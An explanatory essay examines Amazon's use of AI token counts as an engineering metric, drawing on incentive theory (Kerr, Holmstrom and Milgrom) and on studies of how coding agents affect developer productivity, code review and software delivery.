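Besides padding their numbers, people may shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this shift in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, also published in 1975. In one of his examples, universities hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with objective criteria and their attention to highly visible behavior, and a token count is both objective and easy to see.

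*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) notes that Kerr urged organizations to reward the behavior they want. That is hard when they can't measure the behavior. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what an employer should do in that case.

Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expected it to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary.

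In the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one it can't. The employer sees *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is a random error with variance *σ*², and pays a wage of *β* + *αx*. Here *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus for each unit of measured work. The work benefits the employer by *B* and costs the worker *C* in effort, and both depend on *t*₁ and *t*₂. If the worker does some of each task, the best bonus is

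*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more of each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much more tiring one becomes when the worker does more of the other. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The numerator is the gain from the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk (*r*).

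Suppose the measure is perfectly accurate, and a unit of measured work is worth $1 to the employer and a unit of unmeasured work $3. If each measured unit displaces a fifth of an unmeasured one, the best bonus per measured unit is $1 minus 60 cents, or 40 cents. If it displaces half, the best bonus is $1 minus $1.50, or minus 50 cents, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful and can be measured perfectly.

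Work on one task can also help with the other. If each unit of measured work makes the unmeasured work easier and adds a fifth of a unit of it, the best bonus rises to $1.60. This is a serious argument for rewarding AI use, because an engineer who learns to hand routine code to an agent may have more time for customers.

In the extreme case where an hour of either task is equally tiring, any bonus moves all of the worker's attention to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the neglected task is essential, the employer does best by paying only a fixed salary, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for engineers who care about their work, but less so for those who wouldn't try a new tool without a bonus.

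Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Amazon's "Renaissance developer" role combines them, because the same person writes code, learns what customers need and is responsible for the result. Their model implies that the more hard-to-measure work a job includes, the weaker the rewards for its easily measured work should be.

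### Why token counts are easy to inflate

Drilling students for a test at least teaches them something, but padding usage produces nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss that kind of manipulation in a footnote. When workers can raise a measure by wasting resources, the employer has to weigh the waste against the extra real work the reward brings.

For tokens, the loss can be large because padding takes so little effort. Suppose that *m* useless tokens cost an engineer *km*²/2 in effort, and that each one is worth *a* to the engineer in standing. The engineer pads until one more token takes as much effort as it earns, which gives

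*m* = *a*/*k*.

Halving *k*, the effort that padding takes, doubles the amount of padding. One instruction can keep an agent busy all night, so *k* is close to zero and even a mild wish to look good can produce a very large token count. A company that ranked its salespeople by travel expenses would have a similar problem, but the effort of travelling would limit the padding.

The company also pays for the tokens its engineers use. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes the same problem in teams that develop AI agents. A team judged on the quality of its agent's answers has good reason to keep using more tokens for small improvements, because the organization pays for them.

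Managers can't easily distinguish the waste from exploration. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate employees supervising a coding agent. Some were told to keep asking for more work, and others to get a correct result with few tokens. On real bug reports, the first group solved 48.8 percent of the tasks using 21,100 tokens per task, and the second solved 48.2 percent using 9,400. More than half of the first group's tokens seem wasted overall, but on the hardest bugs that group solved 39.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for the second. A token total alone therefore doesn't show whether an engineer wasted tokens or used them to work through a hard bug.

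The experiment shows why a manager can't treat a high count as proof of padding. It doesn't show how real people respond to a ranking, because the simulated employees were following instructions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) adds that employers can rarely check what the tokens were for. Unless a company arranges otherwise, its AI provider reports token totals without the text of the sessions, and most companies keep no record of that text. Among 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, the 90th percentile of spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th in weeks with similar numbers of commits, or saved code changes. The ratio depended on how many commits the engineers made.

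Xu and colleagues propose rewarding verified results per dollar instead. Padding lowers that ratio, so this would remove the reward for pure waste. But a ratio can discourage good work. Suppose an engineer fixes ten bugs with $100 of tokens, and an eleventh would take another $20. Fixing it lowers the score from 10 bugs per $100 to about 9.2, even if the repair is worth $1,000 to the company. Microsoft's call for "more impact per token" would have the same weakness if managers turned it into a score.

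### The long argument over lines of code

Software companies had a similar problem with lines of code, which, according to Agarwal and colleagues, became a measure of productivity because they were easy to count. Critics have long objected that programmers can pad their code to raise the count, and that those using expressive languages score lower because they need fewer lines for the same job.

People kept using lines of code anyway, because a program's size is related closely enough to the effort of writing it to help estimate costs. A manager planning a project can learn from knowing that a similar program ran to 200,000 lines, but would be unwise to pay programmers by the line.

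Researchers later developed broader frameworks, and two of the best known, SPACE and DORA, measure output, outcomes and the way people work. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither measures the resources used, an omission that mattered less when the main input was people's time. Token counts fill that gap, but Agarwal and colleagues recommend using them for resource accounting at most.

Token counts are a worse basis for judging people than lines of code in at least one respect. Colleagues can read and criticize a padded program, but someone who inflates their token count may leave nothing behind except a charge on the bill.

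### When an imperfect measure helps

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some targets do more good than harm. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organizations often have two contradictory goals, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to serve both. A company that wants its engineers to experiment with AI and to be frugal has two such goals. It might reward experiments for a few months and accept some waste.

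A falling correlation doesn't prove that a target has failed, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the correlation as only a first check and recommends looking at what happens to the goal itself. If each of the five engineers had learned something during the contest and produced one more unit of value, the correlation after the ranking would still be zero, but the team's total value would have risen by a third, from 15 to 20. The price of tokens would determine whether that gain was worth 110 wasted units.

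A ranking sets no upper limit on usage, because someone can always overtake the leader, while a minimum gives people no reason to continue once they have reached it. If the company had asked everyone to use at least 20 units, only A would have had to add any. The total would have risen from 150 to 160, and the correlation would have been 0.97. A low minimum suits a company whose first aim is to get people to try a tool. Meeting it doesn't show that they learned anything, since one idle prompt may be enough.

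Low counts are also easier to interpret than high ones. If the records are complete, a count of zero means someone hasn't used the tool, and a manager can ask why. Amazon's leaders have this sort of conversation in mind when they ask managers to look into the 10th percentile.

### How to keep a measure from becoming a target

A company first has to decide why it is counting tokens. Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which makes performance management software, recommends naming the business outcome, then the behavior that would show progress toward it, and then the daily activities that support that behavior. "I wouldn't leave surface-level activity data up for anybody to interpret," Collins said in Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). If a company collects token counts to forecast its bill, department totals without individual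 names may be enough.

The count also becomes a target if it affects anyone's pay, promotion or job security, or if it brings informal rewards such as badges, praise from executives or a place near the top of a public list. A manager who never mentions tokens in a review but always gives the best projects to the heaviest users has made the count a target.

Employees have to believe all this, because they act on what they expect their managers to do. Suppose an engineer earns $125 an hour, needs one hour to set up an agent that pads the count, and would gain $20,000 from a promotion. Leaving aside conscience and the risk of getting caught, padding is worth the hour if the engineer thinks it has more than a 1 in 160 chance of deciding the promotion. An official assurance would have to be extremely convincing to bring the engineer's estimate below that. One remark about low AI use in a colleague's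 review, like the one an Amazon employee described, could undo the assurance.

Employees have more reason to believe a rule they can check. A company could keep individual counts out of the system managers use for reviews, remove questions about AI use from promotion forms, and openly promote people who use few tokens and do excellent work. Making padding harder or riskier would also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that limits can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure. A spending cap restricts padding without requiring anyone to judge engineers' motives, but if it is too low, it also stops useful experiments.

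Managers can't use counts to start conversations if they aren't allowed to see them. Collins wants data to help managers coach their teams, but the manager who coaches an engineer often writes the engineer's review too. Engineers may not admit that an agent wasted a week to the person they expect to decide on their raise. The company could instead give individual counts to someone with no say over pay, such as an engineer who helps other teams with AI tools. That person could ask about unusually high or low use and tell managers about common obstacles without naming anyone.

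Someone has to track results separately from the usage count and drop the count when it stops being useful. A measure meant to get people to try a tool should have an end date.

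## Does heavier AI use produce better engineering results?

Amazon's engineering leaders say their input metrics correlate well with results, but the memo that Terkowitz introduced gives no data. Research at other companies supports part of the claim. Engineers who use coding agents regularly merge more code, and the agents probably cause some of the increase. But the gain shrinks sharply between writing code and releasing a product, and the heaviest users use far more tokens on each change.

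### Four explanations for the correlation

If Amazon compared its teams and found that those with higher token counts delivered more software, AI might be the reason, because a team that gives routine work to agents can finish more of it. In that case, other teams could expect to deliver more by using agents in the same way.

Strong teams may also adopt AI first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Its main measure was the pull request, a proposed code change that reviewers check before it joins the main program. Early adopters were ahead of their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they used AI. If output followed a bell curve, a typical early adopter would have been ahead of at least 19 in 20 colleagues.

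*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a similar but weaker tendency at Microsoft. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, than engineers who had created none.

A heavier workload can also raise both token use and code output. A team with a launch in two weeks writes more code, runs more tests and uses more tokens than it does in a quiet month, whether or not the agents save any time.

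An agent can also increase both token use and lines of code just by writing a needlessly long program.

All four explanations can be true at once. But a manager who asks a team to use more AI is relying on AI being the cause.

### Amazon's pilot with 50 teams

The nearest thing to public evidence for the memo's claim is a pilot in Amazon's retail division. Liguori (2026), in *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, describes how the division followed 50 ordinary teams for most of a year as they worked on existing software, and measured deployment velocity, or how quickly a team gets changes to customers. Half the teams gained less than threefold. The other half had a median gain of 4.5 times, and a few teams gained more than tenfold.

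The median of the better half is the 75th percentile of the whole group, so a typical team's gain was closer to three times. Amazon's post *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, by Swami Sivasubramanian, gives the median gain as 4.5 times without this qualification.

The two accounts also describe the pilot's design differently. Sivasubramanian calls it an experiment in which half the teams used existing approaches and half used workflows adapted to AI. The difference between the halves is good evidence for the new workflows if Amazon assigned the teams beforehand. But Liguori's account suggests that Amazon sorted them afterwards by how much they had gained, in which case one half was certain to show larger gains than the other.

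Either way, the pilot compares how teams worked more than how much AI they used. According to Liguori, the weaker teams had added AI assistants to their old routines, while the stronger ones had reorganized their work. Neither account reports token use.

Amazon's most striking results came from teams with unusual expertise. Six engineers rebuilt the system that runs models for Bedrock, Amazon's AI hosting service, in 76 days. Amazon had expected the work to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. Two of the six were distinguished engineers, and others were among the company's strongest experts in the field.

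Six engineers at Prime Video made 556 commits in a 10-day sprint, compared with a baseline of 96, and cut their estimate for a project from 90 weeks to 24. They had few meetings and no on-call duties, and a senior engineer had spent the previous three weeks dividing the work into well-defined tasks. The team credited three factors with a gain of 1.5 times each: faster routine work, uninterrupted concentration, and quick access to expertise through agents. Together these make a gain of 3.4 times. The concentration came largely from the engineers' clear schedules, which a company can arrange without AI. Without that factor, the gain would be 2.25 times. The team also had not finished the project when it made the 24-week estimate.

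### What randomized experiments found

An experiment can separate AI's effect from talent and workload by randomly assigning who uses AI, or on which tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. AI raised productivity by 26 percent on average. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The trial tested an early autocomplete tool, which suggested code as the developer typed, so it is weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

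The research organization METR got the opposite result with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source projects. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

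That interval only just excludes zero, and 16 people are a small sample of a particular group. The tools also improved quickly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that later models, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, needed far less guidance than earlier ones. The participant found a slowdown believable a few months earlier, but much less so by the time of writing.

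METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. This time, METR estimated that AI sped up both groups. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

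METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept certain tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take a person 20 hours.

The effect on the results can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, or 24 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

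METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer could start one and work on something else until it finished. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speedup at 6 percent. An attempt to correct for the missing tasks and developers raised the estimate to 20 percent, using assumptions that deliberately favored a large effect.

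METR therefore decided to change the design. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce bias from task selection, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI and make a real effect harder to detect.

Studies that use fixed tasks also have limits. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 76 people had 25 minutes to work on programming problems, 62 of them with AI and 14 without. All 10 participants who solved every part correctly had used AI. But because the AI group was so much larger, there would be about an 11 percent chance of all 10 coming from it even if AI made no difference.

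By December 2026, the tools in METR's first trial were at least a year and a half old. The second trial began with the agents of August 2025, which predate Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, though it is better evidence that experienced engineers can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

### Field studies of coding agents

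Studies of company records cover many more people and newer tools, but the engineers usually choose whether to use AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used engineers who had tried neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. Microsoft's engineers already had AI tools in their code editors, so this gain was in addition to what those tools provided.

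As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up rollout date in October 2025. They found a difference of about minus 1 percent, close to the expected zero. This makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead, but it doesn't rule out that something else affected them in January, such as a push to finish a product.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents, so lasting differences in skill between engineers don't affect the result. In weeks with three days of agent use, engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests than in weeks without any. In weeks with five or more days, they merged 50 percent more. Workload could still explain part of this, because an engineer on vacation for a week uses no agents and merges no code, and one in planning meetings all week may do little of either.

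All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. They found that Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users, though people chose their own tools and may have used them for different work.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025, asking engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, active developers were creating 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target.

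Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI. He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output by 46 percent when they compared adopters with coworkers in the same months. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant. These methods may underestimate an effect that grows with experience.

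The researchers also looked for signs that engineers had gamed the target. If engineers had split their work into smaller pieces, pull requests would have shrunk, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers take this as evidence of real work but say it doesn't show how valuable the added code was. Larger pull requests could also mean that agents write longer code for the same job.

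### Do returns diminish as spending rises?

At the same company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer grew only 1.7 times. Part of the increase in spending reflects developers switching from Cursor, because the figures exclude what was spent on Cursor.

Spending another $814 a month was associated with about 18 more pull requests, or about $45 for each additional one, compared with an average of $1.60 in July. But $45 is also the cost of about 22 minutes of work by an engineer at $125 an hour, so the additional pull requests could still be good value if they are useful and easy to review. If AI caused only half of the increase, each pull request it added would have cost $90 in tokens.

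LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing is the new lines of code* reports a similar pattern among 12,000 developers at 200 companies in early 2026. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and developers in the top tenth used about 69 million. The analysis summarizes this as nearly ten times the tokens for twice the output, but the gap in total tokens may be larger. Developers who use ten times as many tokens per pull request and produce twice as many pull requests would use about twenty times as many tokens in total.

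If output rises steadily with each doubling of tokens, these figures imply about 17 percent more pull requests per doubling, and those from He and colleagues imply about 13 percent. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a particular engineer doubled their spending, because heavy users may be doing harder work.

The results differ when use is counted in days. At Microsoft, the gain was more than three times as large with five or more days of use as with three. He and colleagues found large gains among the heaviest quarter of users, gains of 5 to 26 percent among average users, and none among light users. An engineer who starts using an agent every day may be learning how to work with it. Going from one agent to twenty adds tokens but no days, and one person still has to direct and check them all. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore stronger for tokens than for regular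 use. The benefit of both is probably overstated, though, because engineers may use more AI in weeks when they are busy, and strong engineers may use more of it than others.

### What happens to the extra code

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked code closer to the point where it reaches users. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of what they would have produced without these tools.

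| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company would conclude that these developers had become seventeen times as productive if it counted lines of code, but only 30 percent more productive if it counted releases. The correlation Amazon's leaders report could likewise be impressive or modest, depending on what they counted.

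Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Software passes through several stages, and people remain the limit at some of them, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. The researchers estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight at one stage, the result *Y* depends on the amount of code *A* and human effort *H*:

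*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and the result all start at 1. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, the result rises by 21 percent. If code increases tenfold, the result rises by 26 percent, and any further increase in code adds at most a fraction of a percentage point. Doubling both code and human effort doubles the result. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a large increase in code can have so little effect on releases.

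The researchers also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The supply of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. People may not have found the apps yet, or many of them may be poor. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which includes much of what Amazon's engineers write.

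Review is one place where work piles up. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer's load also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also approved more changes without commenting. The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise, but this is a crude test of quality because some faults take months to appear.

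Companies that sell tools to engineering managers report more worrying results. In 2025, Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reported that developers using AI completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their companies delivered software no faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites newer Faros data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than the gains.

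O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, which sells automated software building and testing, analyzed 28 million runs of its customers' checks. Activity rose 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main version of its software fell 7 percent. Builds succeeded 70.8 percent of the time, the lowest rate in five years. These results fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that much of the new code stalls before it reaches users.

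The sellers have a commercial interest in these findings. Faros AI's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) uses the same data on 22,000 developers to argue for "a better way to measure" AI's impact, and Faros sells measurement tools. The sellers' customers may also differ from other companies. The numbers may still be right, but a manager should give more weight to results that independent researchers have also found.

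According to *Tokenmaxxing*, an article on an AI news site, the analytics company GitClear found that regular AI users had 9.4 times as much code churn (code that developers soon rewrite, reverse or delete) as colleagues who didn't use AI. This widely repeated figure doesn't show whether AI users discarded a larger share of their code, because people who write more code usually discard more of it. If regular users had written 17 times as much code, for example, they would have discarded a smaller share.

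DORA, a research program at Google, surveyed developers about software delivery in June and July 2025 for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). More than 80 percent of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, while 30 percent had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Google Cloud reports that greater AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, which it had not been the year before, but was still associated with less stable software. Respondents reported both their AI use and their results, so enthusiasm for AI could have inflated both answers, but it would not explain why they reported less stability.

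### Why profits hardly move

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the code, so it benefits from a large figure. Its earlier internal measures were far lower. O'Reilly reports that in late 2025, Anthropic's engineers estimated a 50 percent productivity boost, and that pull requests per engineer had risen 67 percent.

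Even if every line is useful, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much value. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that without AI, engineers would build less, or build something different. An engineer may be glad to have an agent make six versions of a settings page, but would never have spent six weeks making them by hand.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The survey covers AI in every part of a business and counts companies that see an effect of any size, so the share would not change if those companies' gains doubled. The figure is therefore compatible with large benefits at a minority of companies.

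Faster engineers may not raise profit for some time. For example, a company might have $1 billion in revenue, $100 million in operating profit, and 200 engineers who cost $250,000 each. If AI makes them 20 percent more productive, the gain is worth about $10 million a year in engineering time. At $856 a month per engineer, their tokens cost about $2 million a year.

If the company keeps all its engineers and sells no more than before, its profit falls by the $2 million. To gain from AI, it has to earn more from the software its engineers now have time to build, or spend less on engineering. If it saved the full $10 million, profit would rise by 8 percent. Rivals with the same tools could reduce that gain by adding the same features or cutting their prices.

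### Where AI helps most

The age of the code makes a large difference. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. The slowdown in METR's 2025 study was also in mature projects that the developers already knew well.

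Tasks with clear checks suit agents better. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), Greenamyre, a product manager at AWS, says making tasks verifiable is the biggest single way to improve agents' results. Liguori says some teams built local imitations of live services to use in tests. These always give the same answers, so an agent could test and correct its own work on a laptop. Almost every team Liguori's colleagues interviewed slowed down at first while making changes like these, so a study that measured only the first month might miss the benefit.

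Studies disagree about which engineers gain most from AI. Juniors gained most in the autocomplete trial, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among junior engineers and senior managers than among mid-level engineers, although some of the Microsoft engineers they surveyed thought that experienced people could use agents better. The type of tool may explain some of the disagreement, because autocomplete helps someone who doesn't know what to type next, while agents depend more on their user's judgment.

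At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest gain, about 86 percent. Many had written little code before, so a few extra pull requests could produce a large percentage increase.

These differences make it harder to rank engineers by their AI use. An excellent engineer who maintains an old program with few automated tests may use few tokens because agents help little with that work. An equally skilled colleague on a new project could use agents all day and merge far more code.

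## Does the memo remove the incentive to tokenmaxx?

An engineer who maintains an old program where agents help little now has official permission to say so. Amazon's managers also have a reason to question the heaviest users, which makes topping a token count less rewarding. But the memo still endorses using the counts when people think about their careers. Engineers therefore have a reason to avoid low counts, which they can do by padding their usage a little.

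### An engineer whose work AI does not help

Suppose the engineer tries agents on the old program for two weeks, finds that they keep breaking undocumented features, and writes up six examples. The leaders praise this kind of explanation as good judgment, but they leave the manager to decide whether it is convincing, how long it stays valid, and whether it outweighs a low usage figure in a promotion decision.

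The engineer could pad the count instead. With the earlier figures of $125 an hour, one hour to set up padding and a $20,000 promotion, an eight-hour write-up costs $875 more than padding. The write-up is the better choice if it is at least 4.4 percentage points more likely to save the promotion (875/20,000). Engineers will think it is if they trust the manager, but not if they believe the manager looks only at the number.

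One Amazon employee told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that someone whose teammates used AI for their documents would "end up in Focus", Amazon's performance management tool, for not keeping up. This is one person's fear, and it concerns documents rather than code, but it suggests that comparison with colleagues can create pressure to use AI even without a dashboard.

### An engineer who pads usage

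The leaders offer this engineer no reward. They advise checking whether usage at the 90th percentile brings matching gains. This works against the kind of padding KiroRank encouraged, because an engineer who runs an agent all night to reach the top tenth will have to show what it delivered.

The engineer might get past the check by padding delivery too, but it is easier to pad just enough to reach the middle, where the leaders suggest no questions.

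If the engineer uses 5 million tokens a week and the 10th percentile is 20 million, the engineer needs another 15 million to reach it. At the cached cost of the earlier bug fix ($1.76 for 3.45 million tokens), those would cost about $8 a week, while the 700 million that a nonstop agent uses would cost about $360.

The $8 a week matters less to the company than not learning why the engineer's use was low. A manager who sees an ordinary usage number has no reason to ask about the old program.

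### A manager with both sets of numbers

Suppose a manager has to compare two engineers. One used 5 million tokens a week, merged 9 changes and reduced failed payments by a third. The other used 200 million tokens a week and merged 40 changes, with no visible effect on customers so far. The leaders prefer long-term outcomes, which favors the first engineer, but the second engineer's work may help customers next year. The memo requires the manager to know the tools first-hand, which helps in judging the work, but the manager still has to decide how much weight to give each number.

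A manager who finds the first engineer's explanation convincing may still want the team's adoption to go up, because the leaders approve of using the metrics to think about an organization's performance. If the manager accepts that agents don't suit the engineer's work, the team's adoption stays lower and a director may ask why.

Amazon has its own evidence that individual counts can mislead. At re:Invent 2025, Bethany Otto of Amazon's Software Builder Experience team described a five-year study of tens of thousands of developers (Kazuya also posted an automatic transcript of the talk). Developers with unusually fast code reviews tended to return to their team's average, and the team's speed was the strongest influence on an individual's speed. A promotion panel that compares engineers' throughput across teams is therefore partly comparing the teams.

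### Someone is always in the lowest tenth

Amazon's retail division has more than 2,100 engineering teams, so about 210 are always in the lowest tenth for AI adoption. Even if the share of engineers using AI each week rose from 15 percent to 85 percent for a team at the 10th percentile, managers who follow the advice literally would still have about 210 teams to question. If they questioned only teams below 50 percent, the number could fall to zero.

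A team can also fall into the lowest tenth by chance. If teams barely differ and vacations or deadlines determine their ranking each quarter, a team has a 34 percent chance of landing there at least once in a year (1 − 0.9⁴).

A team can leave the lowest tenth only by overtaking another team, which then has the same reason to raise its own number. If a few teams pad their numbers, the others therefore need higher numbers to look normal.

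A relative measure does have an advantage while the tools are changing quickly, because nobody has to guess how much use is reasonable. Managers could keep that advantage while also looking at the size of the gap. If the 10th percentile is 85 percent and the median is 90, the gap needs little explanation, but a gap between 15 and 60 percent is worth discussing with the engineer. The discussion does no harm if the manager wants to learn from any answer the engineer gives.

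### Neely's criticism and the best reply

Neely summarizes the memo's conflict as "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." Engineers will decide whether their careers depend on reporting honestly or on adopting the tools. If they think adoption matters, Neely argues, they will share negative findings only in private, and leaders will manage the AI program using "filtered evidence". Suppose agents don't help 20 out of 100 engineers, and 15 of those 20 pad their usage and stay quiet. Leaders hear from only five and may conclude that the tools help 95 percent of engineers, when the true figure is 80 percent.

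Neely doesn't object to measuring adoption, accepts that someone has to watch for low use, and credits Amazon with naming the problem in the same document that creates the incentive. For Neely, the test is what happens to the first credible person who reports that a tool did not help, and whether that report reaches senior leaders unchanged.

The memo's best reply is its instruction to share findings with peers as well as the manager. Counting opt-outs can help a manager locate people who have something to report, and the manager will find it harder to bury or soften a finding that colleagues have already read. Managers must also be able to name a task where AI did not help them, so they should expect such findings from their engineers.

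Amazon also has a commercial reason to listen to its engineers, because it sells Kiro and careful accounts of where the tool fails can help improve it. In the November 2025 memo recommending Kiro, the company told engineers that it used their feedback to "aggressively improve" its tools, according to The Star.

This reply shows that a company can count opt-outs and still want to hear bad news. It only partly answers Neely's concern about careers, because the leaders praise people who report a finding but don't protect them from the consequences of a low usage figure. They could do so by excluding usage figures from promotion decisions for anyone who has documented a finding.

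### What are normalized deployments?

Amazon's replacement for KiroRank, normalized deployments, is supposed to measure something closer to useful work, but reporters define it differently. Tilo writes that it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, describes a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. The first definition suggests a count of people and the second a count of software.

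Otto gave the fullest account of a measure with nearly the same name. Amazon's retail business calculates what it costs to get a box to a customer's doorstep, and Otto's team adapted the idea to software. AWS defines the resulting measure, cost to serve software, as

total cost of development, infrastructure and operations / units of software delivered.

For Amazon's microservices, the unit is "normalized production deployments", or releases into live use. Teams with one large program, such as a mobile app, can count pull requests, and some other teams count commits.

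Suppose a team costs $300,000 a month and makes 60 deployments, or $5,000 each. If it spends another $10,000 on useful AI work and makes 80 deployments, the cost per deployment falls to $3,875. If it spends the $10,000 on padding its token use and still makes 60, the cost rises to about $5,167. Cost to serve therefore penalizes tokenmaxxing, as long as it includes the token bill. But if the team spends nothing on AI and splits every deployment in two, the cost falls to $2,500 without any benefit to customers.

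Amazon balances the measure with what Otto called tension metrics, such as the number of high-severity tickets, so it can see within the same period whether a team is shipping faster but breaking more. Otto reported 18.3 percent more weekly deployments per developer and 32.5 percent fewer incident-related tickets per deployment. If both figures cover the same teams and period, incident-related tickets per developer fell by about 20 percent (1.183 × 0.675 ≈ 0.80), so the rise in deployments does not fully explain the drop in tickets per deployment. AWS reports that cost to serve fell 15.9 percent in 2024, but that was before it released Kiro, so the gain is weak evidence about today's coding agents.

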